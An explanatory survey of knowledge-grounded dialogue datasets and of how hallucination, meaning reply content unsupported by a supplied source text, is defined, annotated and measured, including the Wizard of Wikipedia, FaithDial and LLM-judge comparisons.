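# Knowledge-grounded dialogue and hallucination when the source document is supplied

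## The task, and how datasets attach a source text to each reply

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is a natural language processing task in which a system holds a conversation and takes its facts from a text it is given. The system writes each reply using the dialogue history, which is everything the speakers have said so far, and a source text. The source text is the document, passage or sentence supplied for that reply, such as a line from Wikipedia, a film summary or a page from a government website. The reply should respond to the other speaker and stay within what the source text supports.

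Researchers began building large datasets for the task in about 2018, hoping to make chatbots better informed, and soon used them to study hallucination as well. In most of this literature, a hallucination is content in a reply that the source text does not support, even if the content is true. A faithful reply makes only claims that follow from the source text. Because the source text is fixed and visible, a reader can check a reply against it claim by claim, which is much harder with a chatbot that talks freely about the world.

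The systems are language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict the next word and that write by repeating the prediction. Developers usually take a model already trained on general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. Here the examples are conversations between people, with each reply paired with a source text. The human-written reply that a dataset treats as correct is called the gold reply.

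Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, give the set-up in a compact form. The model's input is the source text *K* joined to the dialogue history *X*, and fine-tuning minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X, K)$$

where *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the words of the gold reply. At each position the model has the source text, the history and the gold reply up to that point, and training raises the probability of whatever word the human wrote next. Nothing in the formula asks whether that word follows from *K*. If the human added a remark from memory, training pushes the model towards adding such remarks too.

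A fine-tuned model also retains knowledge from its earlier training, which it can state without any document. This is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can conflict with the source text. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the source text states that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, but a model trained on older data that favours France may still write "France".

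In the early datasets, a person usually picked the source text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages that look relevant and gives them to the model before it replies. Either way, the text may not contain the answer to the other speaker's question. Such a question is called an unanswerable question, and the faithful response to it is an abstention, a reply that says the answer is not in the text.

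### Wizard of Wikipedia

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) complained that chat models at the time tended to "generate and hope", producing generic remarks from what they had retained from training. They wanted conversations that showed what knowledge a speaker had used. Two earlier projects had attached outside text to dialogue, but the speakers had not seen that text while writing, so nobody could tell when it mattered.

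Researchers at Facebook AI Research put crowdworkers in pairs. One, called the apprentice, played a curious learner and saw only the conversation. The other, called the wizard, played a knowledgeable partner and could also see passages from Wikipedia. One of the two chose a topic and spoke first.

Before each wizard turn, the software searched for Wikipedia articles that shared words with the last two turns, one from each speaker, giving rarer words more weight. The wizard then saw the first paragraph of the top seven articles, together with the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's original topic, about 61 candidate sentences in all. The wizard could open any article and click the sentence most relevant to the reply they had in mind, with a limit of one per turn. If nothing fitted, the wizard clicked "no sentence used", which happened 6.2% of the time. The wizard typed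 the reply only after making this choice. Either speaker could end the chat after a minimum of four or five turns each.

Wizards were instructed to use the sentence to write a relevant reply rather than simply repeat it, and to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way if possible.

In one published example, an apprentice who works as a lifeguard describes the job. The wizard clicks a sentence saying that in some areas the lifeguard service also carries out mountain rescues, and replies that they have heard lifeguards in some places help with other emergencies, such as mountain rescues. When the apprentice asks how the wizard knows so much, the wizard talks about spending time around beaches and not being a strong swimmer. The first reply paraphrases the source sentence, while the second is ordinary conversation that no encyclopedia could support.

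In another example, the reply's departure from its source is harder to spot. The apprentice asks whether armadillos are native to a Spanish-speaking part of the world. The wizard picks a sentence giving the range of the nine-banded armadillo as North, Central and South America, and answers that this is where armadillos most commonly live. The reply extends a claim about one species to all armadillos.

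The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns, about nine per dialogue. The main text of the paper gives the number of topics as 1,365, including commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger, but the appendix gives it as 1,431. For testing, the researchers set aside 965 dialogues on topics that also occur in the training data (the "seen" test set) and 968 dialogues on 58 topics that do not (the "unseen" test set).

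The click is the most useful part of this setup for studying hallucination, because it records which sentence the wizard meant to use at the time of writing each reply. A judge can then check whether that sentence supports the reply. Without the record, the judge would have to search some 60 sentences for each claim and guess which of them the wizard had relied on. However, wizards could read everything on the screen but click only one sentence, so a reply may draw on a second sentence that the dataset does not link to it. A judge who sees only the clicked sentence will count the extra fact as unsupported.

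Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, relied on this record to audit a sample of the gold replies and found that more than 60% contained hallucination. They first dropped the wizard turns that had no chosen sentence, which left about 100,000 replies. Their figure for the dataset's size is much smaller than the original 201,999 turns because about half of those turns belong to apprentices, who had no source text.

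### Choosing a sentence and writing the reply

A model that takes the wizard's place has two jobs, choosing a sentence and writing a reply with it. Dinan and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the work. In their two-stage system, one model picks the sentence and a second model, with its own separate training, writes. In their end-to-end system, a single model encodes the dialogue history and all the candidate sentences, scores each candidate against the history, and passes the top-scoring one to the component that writes the reply. Its training minimises a combined loss:

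$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

The first term penalises the model for giving a low probability to the gold reply, much as in the formula of Xue and colleagues. The second penalises it for giving a low probability to the sentence that the wizard clicked. The weight λ sets the balance between them. With λ at zero, the model learns to choose a sentence only indirectly, from whether its choice helps predict the reply. On seen topics, the end-to-end model picked the wizard's sentence 13.4% of the time without the second term and 21.1% with it.

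Those percentages are recall at 1, the share of turns on which the model's first choice is the sentence the wizard clicked. The best dedicated selector reached 25.5% on seen topics, and the best score on unseen topics was 23.7%. On seen topics, picking a sentence at random succeeds 2.7% of the time, and picking by word overlap with the conversation succeeds 5.8% of the time.

The models pick the wizard's sentence one time in four, which is more often than people do. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020), in *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, gave human annotators 20 of the dialogues and asked them to pick the most likely sentence from the pool. The annotators matched the wizard 17.1% of the time, and 83.7% of the time when they could also read the wizard's reply. The sample is small, but the gap is very wide. Several sentences can fit the conversation so far, and the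 reply usually shows which one the wizard used. The models probably do slightly better than people because they trained on thousands of wizards' choices and learned their habits.

Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue*, measured how many source sentences could support the next reply. They stopped 798 of the dialogues at a random turn and asked ten crowdworkers to mark every sentence, out of about 30, that could feed a relevant reply. They set the threshold for relevance at 60% of the annotators. The average turn had eight relevant sentences, and only 41 turns, about 5%, had exactly one. In one dialogue, a speaker asked about favourite guitarists and the wizard chose a sentence on Eric Clapton, but sentences on Buddy Guy or John Mayall would have worked just as well.

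The wizard's own choice fell below the threshold in 160 of the 697 dialogues where it was among the candidates. In one of these, the other speaker mentions having had their heart broken, and the sentence recorded as the wizard's choice comes from a summary of a television episode set on the day before Valentine's Day. A wizard who starts from a sentence like that has to add a good deal from elsewhere to write a sensible reply.

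Eric and colleagues also report a pilot study in which 40 annotators agreed on the wizards' sentences barely more than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The low kappa overstates their disagreement, because on average 77% of them accepted the wizard's sentence as relevant, and kappa drops towards zero when most answers are the same and the items differ little from one another. The count of eight relevant sentences per turn is stronger evidence.

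A mismatch with the wizard is therefore not evidence of hallucination. A model that picks Buddy Guy where the wizard picked Clapton has made no factual error, and its reply can be fully faithful to the sentence it used. Selection does more harm when the chosen sentence is about a different subject from the conversation. In one test conversation with the two-stage system, a person praises Granny Smith apples and the model replies that they have grown in Asia and Europe for thousands of years. That is true of apples in general, so the model may well have restated its sentence correctly but applied it to the wrong subject.

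To study the writing step alone, researchers give the model the source sentence the wizard chose. On seen topics, the end-to-end model's word overlap with the gold reply, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 16.9 to 35.5 when it received this sentence instead of choosing its own. Much of the later work on hallucination, including that of Xue and colleagues, uses this setup. It assumes that the source text is correct and relevant, so a reply that departs from it counts as a failure in the writing step.

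### Looser links: CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat

Other datasets of the same period connect a reply to its text less tightly. For *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) had pairs of crowdworkers talk about films. The dataset, CMU-DoG, uses Wikipedia articles on 30 films, each cut down to four sections. The first gives basic facts such as the cast, the director and some reviews, and each of the others gives a paragraph of plot. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker had the document and had to persuade the other to watch or avoid the film. In the other 1,984, both workers had it and pretended they had just seen the film. The software revealed the sections in order, moving on after three turns (six for the first section, to leave room for greetings). The instructions forbade workers with the document from using outside knowledge.

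CMU-DoG pairs each reply with the section that was current at the time, even if the reply draws on an earlier one. In a printed conversation about *Inception*, the worker without the document asks who directed the film, and the worker with the document correctly answers Christopher Nolan. His name is in the first section, which that worker had already read, but the current section was by then the second, a stretch of plot that does not mention him. A judge who compares the answer with its paired section alone will find no support for it, although it came from the document. The same conversation contains a natural abstention, when the worker with the document is asked whether the film is long and replies that the document doesn't say.

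Zhou and colleagues used BLEU, a score of overlap in word sequences, to estimate how much the speakers used the documents. They put 1,443 of the 4,112 conversations in the lowest of three bands. The estimate is rough because good paraphrase lowers the score, just as ignoring the document does.

*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) did away with fixed roles. The team, at Amazon Alexa AI, gave each worker a reading set about three popular people or things, containing opening passages from Wikipedia, fun facts from Reddit and, in most configurations, a *Washington Post* article. In some conversations both workers had the same material. In others they had different fun facts, or one had fuller Wikipedia summaries, so that each might have something to tell the other. They talked for at least 20 turns. After sending each message, the worker marked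 which section of the reading set it had come from. The options included "personal knowledge", so workers could use outside information, which CMU-DoG had prohibited.

Nobody recorded a sentence. *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (2020) notes the lack of fine-grained links between knowledge sentences and turns, and researchers have filled the gap by computation. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues turned the gold reply *x* and every sentence *k*ᵢ in the reading set into lists of word weights, and took the sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the reply:

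$$\hat{k} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{k_i}\;\frac{x \cdot k_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert}$$

The formula finds the sentence that most resembles the reply, which may not be one the worker used. It returns a sentence even if the worker wrote the reply entirely from memory. People rated how effectively the gold replies used their matched sentences, giving an average of 1.92 on a scale from 0 to 3.

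| Dataset | Dialogues | Utterances | Average source text | What links a reply to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 22,311 | 201,999 | 27 words | The sentence that the wizard clicked before writing |
| CMU-DoG | 4,112 | 130,000 | 215 words | The section current at the time |
| Topical-Chat | 11,319 | 248,014 | 300 words | The section that the worker marked after writing; a sentence only by computed similarity |

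The average lengths come from Dziri and colleagues, who gave them as the reason for running their largest annotation on Wizard of Wikipedia. A judge can check a reply against 27 words much faster than against 300. A longer source text also contains more facts that might support a given claim, so equal rates of hallucination on two of these datasets would not mean that the writers were equally careful. Xue and colleagues split the CMU-DoG documents into sentences and kept only the most relevant one for each reply, to bring the length close to that of Wizard of Wikipedia. This could remove the support that a reply had in the full section.

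The dialogue and utterance counts in the table come from the original papers. Later papers often give different counts, mostly because they count different things. Even the CMU-DoG paper gives two averages for conversation length: 21.43 turns, which counts exchanges between the two workers, and 31, which is utterances divided by conversations. For Topical-Chat, *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) repeats the original totals, whereas the figures from Dziri and colleagues add up to 339,439 "grounded responses". This is more than the number of utterances in the dataset, so the two totals cannot be in the same unit.

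### From chat to questions about an organisation's documents

In all three datasets, people are chatting. Dinan and colleagues found that apprentices ask a question in only 13.9% of the utterances in the Wizard of Wikipedia training data, and a wizard who says they love ice cream is doing the job well. Someone who writes to a benefits office, by contrast, wants an answer that matches the rules.

Feng, Wan and colleagues at IBM Research (2020) designed the *doc2dial* dataset for that situation. They collected 487 web pages from public services in four areas: social security, veterans' affairs, motor vehicles and student aid. The pages average 888 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 4,793 dialogues draw on them.

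Here a program planned each conversation before it was written. The program divided a page into spans, some stating a condition (the user's clothing has been damaged, for example) and others stating what to do in that case, and linked them using headings and connecting words. It then generated a sequence of scenes, each specifying a speaker, a span and an action such as asking or answering. Crowdworkers turned the scenes into sentences, with one person writing both speakers' parts.

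Every planned turn, including the user's, is therefore tied to a span from the outset. In 7,927 of its 31,409 turns, the agent asks the user a question, typically to find out whether a condition applies before it gives an answer. The method has drawbacks. In a sample of 700 planned dialogues, writers rejected about 4% of the turns as impossible to write coherently, and the researchers noticed that other writers bent their wording to fit a poor scene, since the pay was the same either way.

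Doc2Dial also includes unanswerable questions, created by inserting dialogue about another document or subject area. The baseline model identified these easily, scoring 92.1 out of 100, probably because a question about student loans stands out in a conversation about veterans' benefits. A question on the right subject that the document does not answer is a harder test.

In Doc2Dial's main tasks, the system was still told which page to use. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *MultiDoc2Dial*, instead gave it the conversation and the entire set of documents. The system has to find the right passage itself, so the baselines were RAG models. To build the dataset, they cut the Doc2Dial dialogues into segments, at points where the agent had just given an answer and the next turn was not a follow-up question, and joined segments about different pages into new conversations. Contributors rewrote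 more than 6,000 turns that no longer made sense in their new places. The dataset has 4,796 dialogues over 488 documents.

The change introduces retrieval errors, which the earlier datasets had excluded. With the best search method that Feng and colleagues tested, the right passage ranked first for 49.0% of the validation queries and in the top ten for 80.0%. In the remaining fifth of cases, a model could be faithful to everything it received and still give the user a wrong answer. MultiDoc2Dial also leaves unanswerable questions to future work, so models can't learn from it when to abstain.

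Current benchmarks for multi-turn RAG continue this line. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), also from IBM Research, lists among its predecessors MultiDoc2Dial and FaithDial, a corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia. It describes Wizard of Wikipedia itself as "conversational rather than information seeking". *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) added the web pages of banks and telecoms companies, and treats a question as unanswerable when the annotator could find no relevant passage. The form of the task has hardly changed since 2018. In the competition that *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes, 26 teams built systems that take a conversation and a set of reference passages and write the next reply.

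## Why a source text makes hallucination checkable, and where the check stops

Checking a claim from an open conversation requires searching for evidence. *DialFact* (2021), a fact-checking benchmark made from Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, takes its evidence from Wikipedia. *TRUE* (2022) describes the task as deciding whether a reply contains anything verifiable, retrieving relevant evidence, and judging whether that evidence supports the reply, refutes it or does not settle the question. The search is the weak point, because when it finds nothing, the claim may be false or the search may have missed the right page.

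When the source text is supplied, a judge doesn't have to search for evidence. All the evidence that counts is in the source, often a single sentence, and the judge can read all of it. If a claim doesn't follow from the source, the reply goes beyond it, and no further reading could change that. However, this check doesn't determine whether the claim is true, which is what most people care about.

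### A formal definition

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, hired crowdworkers to rewrite the unfaithful wizard replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, and needed a rule for deciding which ones those were. They write *u*ₙ for the reply at turn *n* and 𝒦ₙ for the source text, treated as a set of facts. The reply is faithful if and only if

$$\exists\,\Gamma_n \subseteq \mathcal{K}_n,\quad \Gamma_n \neq \varnothing,\quad \Gamma_n \models u_n$$

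The symbol ⊨ means "entails". A set of sentences entails a reply if the reply is true in every interpretation (roughly, every way the world could be) that makes all the sentences true. A reply is faithful if some part of the source text entails it.

A reply is true only if all its claims are, so one claim that doesn't follow from the source text makes the whole reply unfaithful. A judge can therefore apply the definition to each claim separately. A claim fails if it contradicts the source text, meaning both can't be true, or if it adds something the source text neither confirms nor rules out. Many papers call the first intrinsic hallucination and the second extrinsic hallucination.

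The dialogue history appears in the paper's notation but not in the condition. Taken literally, the definition means that nothing either speaker said earlier can support a reply.

### The surfing exchange

Dziri and colleagues print a conversation in which the apprentice would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard's source sentence defines surfing as a water sport in which the surfer rides the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The wizard answers warmly and asks about sharks nearby. The apprentice then asks where the wizard likes to surf. The wizard's new source sentence is that surfable waves are found mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers.

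| Reply | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The wizard loves to surf | Added | The sentence describes surfing, not the wizard |
| First | Surfers ride the forward face of a moving wave | Supported | It restates part of the sentence |
| First | Riding a wave is exhilarating | Added | The sentence contains no such opinion |
| Second | A hidden cove near the wizard has great waves | Added | The sentence mentions no cove |
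| Second | Surfable waves occur mainly in the Pacific | Added | The sentence names no particular ocean |

The annotators labelled the first reply a partial hallucination because it mixes a supported claim with unsupported ones. Neither reply contradicts its source. A wizard who said that surfable waves occur only in the ocean would have contradicted the source sentence, which also mentions lakes and rivers.

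The second reply was labeled a full hallucination, although one of its claims differs by only one word from a supported claim. A judge could split that claim in two, accepting "surfable waves occur mainly in the ocean" and rejecting "that ocean is the Pacific". The reply would then be a partial hallucination. It is unfaithful either way, but the line between partial and full hallucination depends on how finely a judge divides the claims.

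In the FaithDial version of the first reply, the wizard says it is a bot and cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks, and then paraphrases the source sentence. This is a much better reply from a machine, but it also fails FaithDial's definition, because a sentence about waves does not entail that the speaker is a bot or that the other speaker is afraid of sharks. The workers were following their instructions, which made the wizard a bot that should show empathy and admit when the source text lacks an answer. FaithDial is therefore more permissive in practice than its own definition.

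### Attributable to Identified Sources

Entailment holds between complete statements, but replies in conversation are often fragments. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) address this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* with a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. In their main example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old." A judge cannot check that reply on its own because it names neither the person nor the occasion.

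The judge first asks whether the reply makes sense in its context. If it does, the judge spells out its full meaning, in this case that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The judge then puts "according to the source" in front of that statement and asks whether the result is accurate. It is accurate here because the passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. Formally, the statement passes if a "generic hearer" would affirm it with a chosen level of confidence.

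Rashkin and colleagues ran the two steps separately and hid the source during the first, because annotators who can see the source tend to use it to work out what a vague reply means. One reply that fails the first step is "it is the best team in the NBA", given in answer to a question about how many championships Michael Jordan won. In the second step, the annotators gave one verdict on the whole reply and ignored its relevance. For example, one model listed the bands that led the British Invasion in music when asked in what era it happened. The source supports the list, so this uncooperative reply passed even though it doesn't answer the question.

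Replacing logical consequence with a hearer's judgement makes the test usable, but the result then depends on the hearer. On replies from a conversational question-answering dataset, pairs of trained annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether the source supported the reply. On a sample of 50, the annotators agreed with two of the paper's authors 78% of the time. The authors were stricter, mostly about names. For example, when a passage described a charity founded by "Mayer" and the reply credited John Mayer, the annotators accepted the reply but the authors did not.

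### Support and truth

The instructions to annotators include a passage stating that the New York subway opened in 1904. Changing the passage and the reply can produce replies that are supported by the passage and true, supported but false, unsupported but true, or unsupported and false.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The passage gives 1904 and the reply says 1904 | The passage misprints the year as 1914 and the reply says 1914 |
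| **Unsupported** | The passage gives 1904 and the reply says "late 1904" | The passage gives 1904 and the reply says 1900 |

A check for support passes the top row, including the repeated misprint. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to disregard whether the source was correct, and left source quality to a separate evaluation. The check fails the bottom row, including "late 1904", even though the subway did open in October of that year. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), which supplied the labels that FaithDial's annotators used, likewise counts information against a reply if the evidence cannot verify it, whether or not it is true. A model that corrected the misprint from its parametric knowledge would also fail, because it would contradict its source.

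There is a practical reason to reject true statements that the passage doesn't support. A user who opens the passage to confirm "late 1904" won't find it there, and a judge can't tell the detail from a lucky guess without doing the search that the source text was meant to make unnecessary.

The choice between the two criteria can change the verdict on a great many replies. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the effect in general question answering, where a dataset supplies a short reference answer to each question. For an answer *a* and a set of references *R*, they define two labels, each equal to 1 for a hallucination:

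$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff R \not\models c \ \text{ for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff R \models \neg c, \text{ or } c \text{ is a false specific detail, for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a$$

The upper label flags any claim that the reference does not support. The lower label flags only untrue specific details and claims that contradict the reference. The two differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference.

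The team collected three small models' answers to 300 questions and labelled all 900 by hand for factual correctness, looking things up where necessary. One annotator labelled the whole set, and a second independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. In all, 499 answers were labelled correct and 401 were labelled as containing an error. The team then gave the answers to LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether an answer contains a hallucination. One prompt defined hallucination as anything that contradicted the reference or was not supported by it. Another defined it as contradiction or factual error, and stated that a claim did not count as hallucination merely because it was absent from the reference.

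| Judge | Criterion | Sound answers flagged (of 499) | Faulty answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Not supported | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Contradicted or untrue | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Not supported | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Contradicted or untrue | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not supported | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Contradicted or untrue | 54 | 58 |
| Entailment model | Not supported | 468 | 6 |

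GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the sound answers when the prompt defined hallucination by lack of support in the source, and 15% when it defined hallucination by factual error. The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, so the team tested the effect of wording separately with GPT-5-mini. Giving the support prompt the same structure brought no detectable improvement, and shortening the factual-correctness prompt did not worsen the results. In another test, they deleted the extra details from answers, and the share of sound answers flagged under the support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Most of the disagreement seems to come from true details that the source doesn't contain.

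Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. It received the same instruction to flag unsupported claims but evidently applied it more loosely, so two strong judges given the same prompt can measure different things.

These figures probably overstate the gap for knowledge-grounded dialogue. A reference answer may be a single word, such as "Paris", which supports almost no other claim, whereas the source text in Wizard of Wikipedia is a whole sentence. Flagging a sound answer is also an error only if the goal is to judge truth. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a system must work from supplied evidence.

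### Hard cases

Opinions and personal stories make up much of ordinary chat, and the definition rules out nearly all of them. FaithDial's instructions list opinions, feelings, personal experiences and advice as types of unsupported information, and allow them only where the source text supports them. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, object that this makes a dull conversation partner, and propose setting such sentences aside before checking the rest. Crowdworkers labelled 1,317 sentences from wizard replies. Only 39.9% gave objective information, while 41.0% expressed opinions, feelings or experiences, 10.7% gave agreement or similar feedback, and 8.4% offered suggestions or advice.

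The proposal by Kamei and colleagues would exempt three sentences in five, including some that state facts. In one, the speaker says their low back pain usually improves within a few weeks if they take it easy, which a listener could easily take as medical information. It would be better to separate opinions from autobiography. "Surfing is exhilarating" does little harm from any speaker, but "I love to surf" is false when repeated by a model trained on that reply, though it may have been true of the crowdworker who typed it. FaithDial treats both remarks as hallucination, and the proposal would exempt both.

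Questions and small talk are neither true nor false, so nothing can entail them. Rashkin and colleagues limit their framework to statements and leave questions for later work, but they note that a judge might check what a question presupposes. For example, asking whether someone has seen a film's sequel implies that there is one. Recent LLM judges mostly skip such material. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) has a separate label for sentences that need no source, such as "Enjoy your fruit!", and the judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) excludes filler and hedges. Abstentions such as "The passage doesn't say" are claims about the source text, but no sentence in the passage entails them, so a judge has to check them by searching the passage for the answer.

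Inference over several sentences is allowed, since Γₙ can contain more than one fact. The difficulty is the knowledge that the inference brings with it. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a reply that gives the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy a total of 558. The sum is right, but it supports the reply only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Strict entailment would reject the reply. Most people would accept it, which amounts to adding a set of background facts *B* and requiring

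$$\Gamma_n \cup B \models u_n$$

People can then disagree about what belongs in *B*. If *B* contains everything true, the check becomes open fact-checking again. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) annotates 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and puts a substantial share of them in a separate category for sentences that depend on outside knowledge. Another category, "ambiguous", is for sentences whose verdict depends on interpretation.

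When Dziri and colleagues examined how FaithDial's workers used the sources in their rewritten replies, they counted common-sense inferences and the implications listeners normally pick up as legitimate. In one of their examples, "She finished some of her work" implies that she did not finish all of it. The first statement does not entail the second, because it would still be true if she had finished everything. The judge prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) goes further and lets a specific instance support a general claim. A judge following that rule could accept the reply from the wizard who mistook the range of the nine-banded armadillo for that of all armadillos.

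Judges also disagree about whether facts from earlier in the conversation can support a reply. Rashkin and colleagues let the judge use the history to interpret a reply, but not as support for it. When a user asked for another album by The Verve and a model repeated part of an earlier answer, all five annotators marked the reply as unsupported. FaithDial's instructions likewise list acknowledging what the other speaker said as a type of unsupported information, although the analysis of the rewritten replies accepts inferences from the other speaker's words. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about image-description models, also tests on FaithDial. Its LLM judge accepts a claim if either the passage or the dialogue history supports it. The Verve reply would pass under that rule, so a hallucination rate from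 this judge is not comparable with one that uses the original definition.

The looser rule makes sense for a remark like "sorry to hear you're afraid of sharks". But the history also includes the system's own replies, so if a model claims to surf in one turn and mentions its surfing in the next, the judge will count the second claim as supported. Accepting only what the other speaker has said about themselves would prevent most of these errors.

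The definition fails when a source text contradicts itself. Suppose a web page says in one paragraph that a museum opens at nine and in another that it opens at ten. No interpretation makes both statements true, so there can be no interpretation in which both are true and the reply is false. Under the definition, the page therefore entails every reply, including replies unrelated to anything on it. Requiring the sentences in Γₙ to be consistent with one another rules out those unrelated replies, but "nine" and "ten" both still pass. Both also pass under the prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment*, which instructs the judge to look only for support and ignore conflicts between documents.

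The "according to the source" test works better here, because someone who had read both paragraphs would hesitate to say that, according to the page, the museum opens at nine. This problem is rare when the source is a single sentence from Wikipedia, but it can easily arise when a RAG system gives a model ten passages from different pages.

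## What annotators found in the datasets and in models trained on them

Most early work on hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue tried to improve the models. In 2022, Dziri and colleagues asked whether the models had learned to hallucinate from the human-written replies in their training data. They knew of no earlier audit of these datasets. Annotators checked the human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat against the source texts, then did the same for replies from three models trained on each dataset.

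### Five labels and two groups of annotators

Each reply received one of five labels. The examples come from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source text supports everything in the reply | The source describes dragons as legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures, and the reply repeats this |
| Hallucination | The reply contains unsupported content and nothing that the source supports | The source is about time travellers changing history, and the reply names a favourite Harry Potter story |
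| Partial hallucination | Part of the reply is supported and part is not | The reply agrees with a remark about how people portray romance, then restates the source's definition of love |
| Generic | The reply is vague and gives no factual information | The reply asks whether the other speaker is a fan of hard rock |
| Uncooperative | The source supports the reply, but the reply does not respond properly | The other speaker can't find a job and asks what the wizard does, and the reply explains the purpose of marketing |

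The two hallucination labels cover facts, opinions, feelings and experiences. The standard is strict enough that, in the example of partial hallucination, the unsupported half does little more than agree with the other speaker.

None of the labels separates contradictions from unsupported additions. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* describes a pilot study on separating contradictions, relevant but unsupported statements, and off-topic replies, but the boundaries between these categories were difficult to define and annotate.

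The annotators also classified each reply by what the speaker was doing, using six categories from a linguistic coding system. Disclosure means revealing one's opinions, feelings or experiences, and edification means giving objective information. The other categories are advice, questions, acknowledgement, and confirmation, which covers agreement and disagreement. A reply can belong to more than one category.

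Two linguistics students did the first round of annotation. They trained by discussing the task with the researchers and writing out their reasons for 50 judgements, then labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from the training portion of each dataset. Their agreement on the five labels was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for Topical-Chat. For the speech categories, kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.78.

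In the second round, four crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test and a trial batch labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. On 500 replies judged by three workers each, kappa was 0.75 for the five labels and 0.61 for the speech categories.

### How often the gold replies go beyond the source text

The linguistics students found hallucination in more than 60% of the gold replies in every dataset.

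| Label (% of 200 gold replies) | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| All hallucination | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Entailment | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Uncooperative | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

With samples of 200, sampling error alone gives each total a margin of about seven percentage points either way, so the differences between the three totals mean little. All three datasets are in English, so the rates may not hold for conversations in other languages.

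The datasets differ more in how their replies are unfaithful. Most unfaithful replies in Wizard of Wikipedia mix supported and unsupported content, while those in CMU-DoG usually contain nothing that the paired text supports. This is probably partly because the paired section in CMU-DoG is not always the one the worker used. For example, one reply that Dziri and colleagues print as a hallucination mentions that Justin Timberlake is in *The Social Network*. Its paired text describes a part of the plot about Mark Zuckerberg at Harvard, but the worker may well have read the name in the document's opening section, which lists the cast.

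Other counts for Wizard of Wikipedia are higher than 62.0%. The crowdworkers in the second round found hallucination in 74.4% of the 4,000 replies they checked. When Dziri and colleagues prepared FaithDial, their crowdworkers found it in 71.4% of about 25,000 replies. Rashkin and colleagues used different annotators and their own "according to the source" test, and found that the source sentence supported only 15.6% of 200 gold replies.

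Sampling error can't explain the 12-point gap between the linguistics students and the crowdworkers, since both groups judged random samples of the same training data. The most likely cause is a difference in how they judged. The first question on the crowdworkers' form was whether the reply contained anything unsupported, with facts, opinions and feelings as examples. If they answered "yes", they could only label the reply a full or partial hallucination. That wording may have led them to catch passing remarks that the students let through. This is a guess, because the audit reports no comparison of the two groups on the same replies.

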